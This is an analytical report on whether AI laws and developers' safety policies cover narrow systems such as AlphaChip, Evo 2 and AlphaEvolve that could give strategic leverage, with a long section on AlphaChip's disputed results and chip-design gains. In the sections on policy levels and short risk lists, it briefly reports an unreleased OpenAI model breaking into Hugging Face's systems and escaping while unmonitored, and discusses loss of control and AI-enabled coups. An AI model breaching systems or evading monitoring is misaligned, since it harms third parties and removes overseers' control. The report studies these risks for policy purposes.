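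Military use is the largest gap in the European law. The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a navy commissioned a system to find missile submarines and used it for nothing else, the system would be exempt. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, if the builder also sold the system to oil companies for surveying the seabed, the civilian version would have to comply with any of the Act's rules that applied to it.

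The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which might give the makers of a tool like Evo 2 a second way to avoid its requirements. In the United States, the state laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. So the frontier AI laws would do little to restrain a government that wanted strategic leverage from a narrow system, and governments are the most likely to want it.

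### Does the law name the harm?

If a system passes every test so far, its developer then has to look for the harms that the law lists. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The incident must also involve the model helping someone to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The New York and Illinois definitions are virtually identical, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

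Strategic leverage does not fit this definition. A lead in chip design involves no deaths, property damage or single incident. Codebreaking comes a little closer but can still fall outside it. For example, a general model running inside an algorithm-search program might find a fast way to factor large numbers, which analysts could then use to read another government's messages. The intelligence might be extremely valuable, but the definition would not cover this case because people directed the work and nothing was destroyed.

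The European definition is broader. A systemic risk under the Act can include foreseeable negative effects on public security or on "the society as a whole", and a sudden concentration of power is arguably such an effect. The code of practice that most large developers follow to comply with the Act names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but they make many of the decisions about which ones to include, and a company has little reason to identify its own commercial success as a systemic risk.

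### The federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds the same basic structure in each: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still choose to cover narrow systems.

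The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, again defines a foundation model as "designed for generality of output" and again sets the compute threshold at 10²⁶. But it defines a large developer differently, as one with more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. This test would catch a well-funded laboratory that sells little, which a $500 million revenue threshold can miss, but not a chip-design start-up whose whole advantage is that its model cost little to develop.

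The July text also adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model must not help to develop, which brings it slightly closer to covering the codebreaking case. But it states that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property, so a tool would not count as damaging property just because it bankrupted every rival chip maker. The regulator would have to review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them. If small models turned out to be more dangerous than Congress had assumed, lowering the thresholds would require a new law. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

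Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Licensing at release is a strong control on products, but a weak one on a valuable chip tool, because its owner would probably never release it.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes furthest. It would create federal safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how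 fast their models' capabilities grow or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

If "frontier model" means roughly what it means in the state laws, those limits would not cover a narrow system as a model in its own right, but they might cover it as one of the "inputs" to developing a frontier model. Google uses AlphaChip to design the chips it trains Gemini on, and AlphaEvolve has found ways to speed up that training. Both are arguably inputs, and CAISI might be able to limit how much a company relied on them. The drafters more likely had computing power and automated researchers in mind, and a company could contest any wider reading. The argument also applies only to companies that build frontier models themselves, so it would not cover an independent chip designer or a defence contractor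 with a submarine tracker.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The liability rules would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so they may not cover strategic leverage, which is usually intended.

### China

China regulates AI mainly through its effects on the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. These rules set no compute threshold,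 so they can cover a small model and exempt a huge one. A chip-layout tool used inside a Chinese company would be exempt because it isn't offered to the public, and it wouldn't need a security assessment in any case because its output isn't political.

### Verdicts on the three systems

| System | General enough? | Training computation | EU rules on general-purpose models | California, New York and Illinois |
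|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | No | About 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at most, in the 2021 version | Not covered | Not covered |
| Evo 2 | Probably not | About 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably not covered, and below the systemic-risk line in any case | Not covered |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini is; the search program is not a model | None of its own | Gemini covered | Gemini covered if it passed 10²⁶ FLOP |

Of the three systems, the law covers only AlphaEvolve, and only indirectly, through Gemini. Google would have to check whether Gemini could help with weapons or cyberattacks or lead to a loss of control, but it would not have to report it if Gemini, running inside AlphaEvolve, found an algorithm that put the company a year ahead.

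The most common mistake in this kind of check is to start with the compute threshold. Evo 2's training compute was about a fifth of the EU threshold, but a version trained with five times as much would still not be covered if it produced only DNA, just as the Commission's speech-transcription model would not become general-purpose by growing. Lowering the threshold would therefore be the wrong remedy. If the EU cut its systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP, it would bring in many ordinary chatbots, while Evo 2, at more than twice the new figure, would probably still be exempt. A 2023 US order, since repealed, did set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and Evo 2 would have crossed it.

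## Checking whether a developer's own safety policy covers it

Developers write the definitions in their own safety policies, so a policy can apply to systems that the frontier AI laws leave out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with Californian and European law, applies to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also applies to important agents that only its own staff use. Anthropic also keeps its documents on legal requirements separate from its main safety policy. The promises that go beyond the law are therefore mostly voluntary, and a company can change them when it likes.

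Whether a safety policy covers a particular system depends on which systems the developer tests, which dangers it tracks, and how high it sets the threshold for each danger. A gap in any one of these is enough to let a system through. A company might test everything it builds and still miss a chip-layout tool because its list of dangers doesn't include chip design. Or it might list the right danger but set the threshold so high that the tool never reaches it.

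The version of the policy also matters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Anthropic issued five new versions between February and July 2026, so the weapons threshold that METR quotes from version 2.2 is out of date. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 in April.

OpenAI's policy is version 2, from April 2025, but the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the announcement came after OpenAI found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the policy's highest level for cyberattack, and after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with two new models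 in November, still uses version 2's three categories of danger.

### Systems the policies cover

Google's policy has the narrowest scope of the three. Its glossary limits the policy to models that "display significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks, and have general capabilities near or above those of Google's other models. This wording is close to the EU AI Act's and has the same effect, so the policy applies to neither AlphaChip nor AlphaFold.

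Google says it may run a quick check on models "not on the frontier" to see whether they need a full assessment. But the check is optional and uses features such as a model's size and its scores on tests of general ability. AlphaChip is small, and those tests cannot be run on it.

Google's policy covers specialised systems better. It treats all versions of a model as one model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, so a Gemini model fine-tuned for chip design would probably stay in scope. Google also tries to test a model with the software that people are likely to build around it. That would cover a system like AlphaEvolve, but only for the threats on Google's list.

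OpenAI's scope is much wider. Its policy applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching one of its levels, unless existing safeguards deal with the risk. OpenAI sets no minimum for computation or generality. Its examples of covered systems include internal agents that substantially advance the frontier and small "distilled" models that are unexpectedly capable. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides doubtful cases.

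In practice, this scope depends entirely on which dangers the policy lists. A chip-layout tool could not plausibly reach the levels set for biological weapons or cyberattack, so OpenAI would have no reason to test it.

Developers do test specialised models in the fields their safety policies list. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model that OpenAI assessed for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. It also reports the model's performance in medicinal chemistry and genomics, but under the heading of beneficial capabilities. If the model gave one drug company or country a long lead in those fields, OpenAI would have measured the ability behind that lead but classed it as a benefit.

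Anthropic's levels apply to "AI systems", whether or not they are general. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models. The reports must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This wording is well suited to catching narrow systems, but Anthropic's business rests on one family of general models, Claude. Google's policy excludes narrow systems, although Google has the most important ones.

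### Dangers on the lists

All three companies track biological and chemical weapons and some form of automated AI research. Google and OpenAI also track cyberattacks. Google adds radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic has a level for misaligned systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings.

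A system that gives strategic leverage will meet one of these levels if its leverage comes from a listed danger, most obviously cyberattack. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026), and by September 1 it had concluded that Astra had (*Path to Astra*). A state would need an ability like this for the surprise cyber strike in Mitre's Senate testimony. OpenAI's policy caught Astra's ability because hacking is on the list, and would have done so whether or not it gave anyone an advantage over a rival state.

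Only Anthropic lists strategic leverage as something like a separate category. One of its levels covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. Chip design is not among them, but the list isn't exhaustive and chip design would be easy to add.

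For now, though, Anthropic evaluates its models under this level only for AI research. Its stated reasons are that AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to test than the other fields, and that a model that sped it up enough would soon bring on all the other threats. So a Claude model could in principle become very good at designing weapons or robots without any of these evaluations detecting it directly.

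### A slow shift in power under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has published the criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track, so we can check whether strategic leverage meets them. Suppose an internal agent designs chips so well that its owner's computing power grows 5.2-fold a year instead of fourfold, as in the earlier example of a growing lead. OpenAI would track this danger only if it met all five criteria.

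The danger has to be "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm. One such path runs from better chips to more computing power, then to better weapons or AI, and finally to coercion or war. The path is long, but the criterion doesn't limit its length.

The danger also has to be "measurable", with tests that closely track the potential for harm. Engineers can easily measure how fast a chip runs, but the agent's leverage depends on what rivals have, which no test of the agent alone can show. The danger probably fails this requirement, or at best passes it doubtfully.

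The "severe" criterion is even harder to meet. OpenAI's threshold is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A growing lead in chips doesn't directly kill anyone. Rival chip makers might lose hundreds of billions in sales, but it would be odd to count the whole sum as damage, because most of that money would go to the agent's owner and customers would get better chips. The danger meets the threshold only if the harm includes the war or coercion at the end of the path, and then the case for it depends on every earlier step.

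An outcome is "net new" only if nobody could achieve it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The agent might well pass this test, though a sceptic could object that companies and countries have often built long leads in chips by ordinary engineering.

The last criterion is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or nothing feasible can put it right. After one year the lead is 2.3 months, and rivals can copy the chips, hire away the engineers or spend more. After five years the lead is about 11 months, and they can still do most of those things. At some point they may no longer be able to, but no single year stands out as the one when the harm happened, so a company that applies this criterion year by year would never find the right moment to add the danger to its list.

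OpenAI could read the criterion more broadly. The criterion applies to an outcome "once realized", and a decisive strategic advantage might well be irremediable once somebody has it. OpenAI has already reasoned in roughly this way about AI self-improvement, which it tracks because a rapid rise in AI capabilities that is hard to follow from outside could have severe, hard-to-predict consequences. The path from self-improvement to harm is about as indirect as the path from chips to harm.

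OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, however, is a precedent for excluding such systems. It dropped persuasion in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework because persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI could give the same reasons for not tracking shifts in power between states.

Strategic leverage would fit on OpenAI's list of "research categories" without any change to the five criteria. The list covers dangers that don't yet meet those criteria but could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these dangers and to publish summaries where it can. Nuclear weapons are on the list, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

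### How high the levels are

The levels for automated AI research matter most here, because a tool for improving chips or algorithms might help a company reach them.

Anthropic would consider its level met in either of two cases. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress might speed up dramatically, which Anthropic defines as doubling, probably because of automated AI research. Doubling here means as much progress in one year as two normal years would bring. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms:

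one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

A doubled pace therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, though a reader might expect 18-fold. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it did not mean doubling its researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less.

A single narrow tool would have great difficulty reaching this level. If a chip tool made computing 30% more effective, the year's gain would rise from 9-fold to 11.7-fold. Comparing the logarithms, as in the lead-time formula, gives

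ln(11.7) / ln(9) ≈ 1.12

or a pace 12% faster than normal for one year. To double the pace, the tool would have to make computing nine times as effective within the year. Even then, Anthropic counts a doubling only if automated research or engineering could plausibly account for much of it, and it lists extra computing power among the causes that don't count. The benefit of faster chips might look like exactly that.

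A company could also build a large lead without reaching Anthropic's threshold. If it improved its AI at one and a half times the normal pace, it would stay below the threshold but make a 27-fold gain in a year. A rival that started at the same point and kept to the normal pace would be six months behind after one year and a year behind after two.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold is not crossed when AI tools only keep progress from slowing down. This suits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps getting faster, but it doesn't suit measuring leverage, which depends on how a developer compares with its rivals. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain would otherwise take two years. Anthropic would not consider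 its threshold crossed, because it compares the pace with its own past. But a rival without the tools would manage only the threefold gain, and would be a full year behind after one year.

OpenAI has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November, but its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

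OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of developing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024. Three months at that speed would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace, so a rival that hadn't sped up would be a year behind before OpenAI could confirm the second condition.

Google's "acceleration" level applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. This threshold depends on an outcome, but Google doesn't specify how large the speedup must be, so "substantially" could mean 20% or 200%. Google expects the acceleration to come more from systems of models built into its workflows than from any one model. AlphaEvolve fits that description well, though its gains may not be large enough to meet the threshold. The level applies only to frontier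 models, so Google could attribute a speedup to Gemini if Gemini wrote better training code, whereas if AlphaChip made the chips faster, no model within the policy's scope would be responsible.

Companies also find it hard to tell whether they have reached these levels. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier and lower threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher. But it admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. In its newer Risk Reports, Anthropic has to address whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, and explain its reasoning.

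### What happens after a model reaches a level

Even when a policy catches a system, the response may not reduce its owner's leverage. OpenAI requires only stronger security for a model that reaches High on self-improvement. Google also recommends tighter security for a model at its acceleration level and wants safeguards before external or high-risk internal use, but it lets development continue. These measures make sense against theft and misbehaving models, but they also prolong the owner's advantage by making the model harder for rivals to steal.

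OpenAI's stronger response, at its Critical level, is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done when it wrote version 2. Axios reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. These delays gave rivals some time to catch up, though OpenAI made them to improve security.

Anthropic comes closest to treating a lead as a reason for caution. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has a model that crosses the automated AI research threshold, or will have one very soon, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but the promise lapses once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

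Anthropic also recommends that every developer at this level prevent its insiders, including the chief executive, from getting around its rules on how they may use its models. Anthropic doesn't commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. Still, companies rarely plan for the possibility that the danger comes from their own leadership.

### Other developers and companies without a policy

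Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA also have policies. The table uses the versions they published in 2025, so anyone applying it to a real system should check for later versions.

| Developer | Systems covered | Dangers tracked | Level for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (3.1) | Frontier models with "significant generality" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google AI research team |
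| OpenAI (2) | Any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a level | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | An expert assistant for every researcher (High); a generation in a fifth of the 2024 time (Critical) |
| Anthropic (3.4) | Public models and some internal ones | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems; automated research in key fields | All its researchers replaced, or progress doubled |
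| Meta (2025) | Its most advanced general-purpose models | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | None |
| Microsoft (2025) | Models near the frontier on tests of general ability | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy | Part of advanced autonomy |
| Amazon (2025) | Frontier models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research | Full automation of frontier model development |
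| xAI (2025) | Its Grok models | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | None |
| NVIDIA (2025) | Its own models, scored by capability, use and autonomy | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | None |

Microsoft's method can exclude a narrow system before anyone has considered its dangers. Microsoft first looks for signs of strong general ability, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and examines a model more closely if it finds them. AlphaChip would show none of these. NVIDIA's scoring depends less on generality, but none of the dangers it lists involve chip design, even though NVIDIA designs chips and uses AI to do it.

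The other four companies in METR's comparison are Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. None of the twelve mainly makes chip-design software or weapons. Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest sellers of chip-design software, are missing, and so are the big military contractors. Some of the missing companies may have unpublished internal rules, but they have had little reason to write a frontier safety policy, because neither the Seoul commitments nor the American state laws call for them to have one.

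Military contractors work under other rules, such as the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which is meant to keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A system that tracked submarines and left the firing to a crew would raise few problems under that directive, even if it upset the balance between nuclear powers. If a contractor built such a system on a model from OpenAI or Google, the developer's policy would apply to the underlying model, but only for the dangers the policy lists.

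### Why the lists are short

The developers justify their short lists mainly by the need for focus. OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and it handles lesser risks elsewhere. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Google chose its fields because its early research suggested that severe risks were most likely to arise there, and it continues to look for other fields.

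The argument from focus has considerable merit. Testing for a danger properly takes experts and time, and a threshold that nobody can measure is easy to ignore. A policy that applied to every competitive advantage would apply to every good product. Companies also have an obvious interest in not treating their own success as a hazard, but the argument would be reasonable even if they didn't.

Critics answer that the short lists leave out the dangers from whoever controls the AI. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought warned that a small group could seize power if it alone had access to very advanced AI abilities in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Of these, most company policies cover only cyber offence.

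Other critics doubt that the thresholds are adequate even for the dangers the framework lists. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyberattack. It points out that cyberattack is the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment.

The Hugging Face breach gives the critics some support. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. This happened even though cyberattack had been on OpenAI's list for years. A company is even less likely to notice an unexpected ability in a field where it runs no tests.

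Anthropic's reason for testing only AI research is the best of the developers' arguments, and it works well for general models. A general model that can do the work of a weapons laboratory can probably do much of the work of an AI laboratory too, so testing its AI research ability gives some warning that it could do weapons work. A narrow system's abilities aren't linked in this way, so AlphaChip would score zero on any test of AI research even if it became ten times better at laying out chips.

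## Estimating the leverage of chip-design systems

The more a chip's performance depends on its layout, the less AlphaChip would have to improve to give its owner real power over rivals. Layout is only one stage of chip design, and design is only one of the factors that determine how much computing capacity a company has.

### From specification to silicon

Engineers first design the chip's architecture, which includes how many processing units it has, how memory supplies them with data, and which instructions and number formats they use. They then write the logic in a language such as Verilog, and software turns that code into a netlist, which lists the components and the wires connecting them. During layout, they place the components and route the wires. They check the design at every stage, because a mistake found only after manufacture can delay the chip by months. At tape-out, the company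 sends the finished design to a factory, which etches it onto silicon wafers.

Ordinary software has done much of the work between architecture and tape-out for decades, and AI now helps with all of it. Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus use machine learning to find good settings for the companies' other design programs. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had taken 100 commercial designs to tape-out with DSO.ai and had cut power use by up to 25%. The 25% figure is the seller's best case, and rivals can buy the same program.

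Language models also write circuit logic. VerilogCoder, a team of AI agents built by Nvidia researchers, solved 94% of a standard set of small Verilog exercises. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents in chip design, also cites Saarthi, an agent for formal verification (proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification). AI can help tune a chip factory, but the factory still has to process the wafers.

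### How AlphaChip lays out a block

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as memory controllers and computing cores. Strictly speaking, AlphaChip works within one block at a time and places its "macros", large components that are mostly memory. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, set this up as a game. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and puts one macro into a free cell on each turn. Once all the macros are down, a simpler program spreads clusters of much smaller logic gates among them, treating the wires as springs. Only then does AlphaChip receive a reward:

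reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion measures how many wires must run through the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. To estimate wirelength before any wires exist, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and adds its width to its height. Three points at (0,0), (3,1) and (2,5) need a rectangle 3 wide and 5 tall, so the estimate is 8. A neural network chooses each component's position, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to higher final rewards.

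There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 clusters on a grid of 1,000 cells. AlphaChip also learns little from each attempt because the reward comes only at the end. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) presents a method that tries to fix this weakness by learning from experts' layouts. To address these difficulties, Google trained AlphaChip for two days on other blocks, then for up to six more hours on each new one.

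Mirhoseini and colleagues compared AlphaChip with human engineers and with RePlAce, an academic program, on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). AlphaChip had the smallest worst-case timing error, the amount by which the slowest signal misses its deadline, on all five blocks. But the engineers had a smaller total timing error than AlphaChip on three of them. AlphaChip's five layouts used 13.59 watts in total, 3.8% less than the engineers' 14.12 watts, and a single block accounted for four-fifths of that saving.

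Google has since relied on AlphaChip more with each TPU generation. It used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, according to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

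Chip-layout specialists doubted the 2021 results almost at once. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code in 2023 and found that older methods did better. Goldie and colleagues replied that the group had not run the method properly. The group then repeated the work, and *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) addressed most of the complaints.

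| | Google's 2021 method | 2023 test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on other blocks | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |
| Length of training | Up to 6 hours a block | Too short, according to Goldie and colleagues | Up to twice the recommended number of rounds |

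The revised test still used less hardware than Google had. Cheng and colleagues cite Google's guidance that adding collecting programs speeds up training without improving the result, and they extended their runs.

The comparison covered nine cases: three designs in each of three manufacturing technologies. One alternative to AlphaChip was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It makes random moves and swaps, keeps the improvements, and accepts worse layouts less and less often as it runs. Annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own reward in six of the nine cases, and Cadence's commercial placer produced the shortest wiring in eight. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. However, AlphaChip had smaller total timing errors than annealing in six cases.

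The difference in computing time was much larger. On one design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, annealing used 896, and Cadence's placer used fewer than three. Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's reward poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Its rank correlation with the worst timing error was 0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

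Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, makes a broader attack in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). One of his charges is that Google did not disclose feeding AlphaChip starting positions from commercial software, a step that improved key results by 7–10% in the 2023 test. This charge has weakened, because Goldie and colleagues saw no loss when they removed the step on a newer TPU block, and Cheng and colleagues' revised test also found that it made little difference.

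Markov also argues that Google's use of AlphaChip doesn't prove it is better, because companies often use their own tools on parts of a chip that don't limit its speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and co-wrote one of the unpublished studies that the critique relies on. Markov also alleged misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. *Nature* investigated the 2021 paper, let it stand and published an addendum in September 2024.

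Researchers still dispute whether AlphaChip beats the best commercial software on Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind test at Google in May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Licence terms kept them from publishing the comparison, and outsiders don't have the TPU blocks. Google and DeepMind did not supply any benchmark results when Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked for them. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 claims.

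The dispute matters less for judging leverage than its intensity suggests, because whichever side is right, the difference is single-digit percentages. In the nine cases, the largest power saving that Cadence's placer made over the pre-trained AlphaChip was 8%.

### Chips that AI has largely designed

By late 2026, start-ups were using AI for much more than layout. Architect Labs announced in August that its system had designed and checked an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, reports 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. But no factory had made Redwood, and the 3.4 figure was a projection from measurements of the design running on a reprogrammable chip.

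Frostbite, a processor from another start-up, is more interesting because AI agents designed the architecture too. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in sequence. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten. On the other 15, the advantage fell to 3.83 times. Testing on those 15 is a good check against designing to the test, but these results also came before manufacture, and an in-order core is a weak baseline.

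Goldie and Mirhoseini have left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips that AI runs on. In November 2026 the company released a language model with 65 billion parameters, a general-purpose variant of the one that powers its chip-design platform. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* gives a training set of 12 trillion tokens and a total development cost of $32 million. The usual rule puts the main training run at

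6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is under half the European threshold for systemic risk and about 1/21 of the American one. Ripple writes text and code, so unlike AlphaChip it probably counts as a general-purpose model in Europe. It would still escape the heavier duties there unless the Commission designated it. The announcement reports a strong score for coding and none for chip design, so it gives no basis for estimating Ricursive's leverage.

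### What better design is worth

AI computing grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more. *From AGI to ASI* gives yearly growth factors of 2.5 for spending and 1.5 for computing per dollar. In logarithmic terms, spending accounts for about 69% of the growth and cheaper hardware for about 31%.

Design and manufacturing share the hardware part. In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold gain in the AI performance of a single Nvidia chip over about ten years:

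16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2 (skipping zeros) × 2.5 (manufacturing) = 1,000

On this account, manufacturing supplied only 13% of the gain in logarithmic terms, and architecture supplied nearly all the rest. If the same split held for the cost of computing, design would explain about a quarter of the growth in AI computing. This is a crude estimate, since Dally was measuring speed per chip and had Nvidia's designs to promote. Some of the gains also can't be repeated, because number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4 and can't shrink much further. Still, the estimate suggests that a system like Frostbite's, which works on architecture, could matter far more than AlphaChip.

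A design tool can help its owner through better chips, faster design or lower labour costs. The table applies the lead-time formula to better chips. It assumes that no rival has the tool and that electricity limits the owner's computing, so chips with twice the performance per watt do twice the work.

| Gain | Multiple of computing | Lead if frontier computing grows 4-fold a year | Lead if it grows 10-fold |
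|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip's 3.8% power saving in 2021 | 1.04 | 10 days | 6 days |
| Cadence's largest power saving over AlphaChip | 1.09 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Twice the performance per watt, in half the data centres | 1.5 | 3.5 months | 2.1 months |
| Twice the performance per watt, everywhere | 2 | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Frostbite's 3.83 times, if it held for AI chips | 3.83 | 11.6 months | 7 months |

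Even ten days is a generous estimate for AlphaChip, because the saving was measured against human engineers on five blocks, and AlphaChip doesn't lay out a whole TPU. The last row is hypothetical. Nvidia and Google have spent years improving their AI chips, and nobody has shown that an AI system can improve them by another factor of four.

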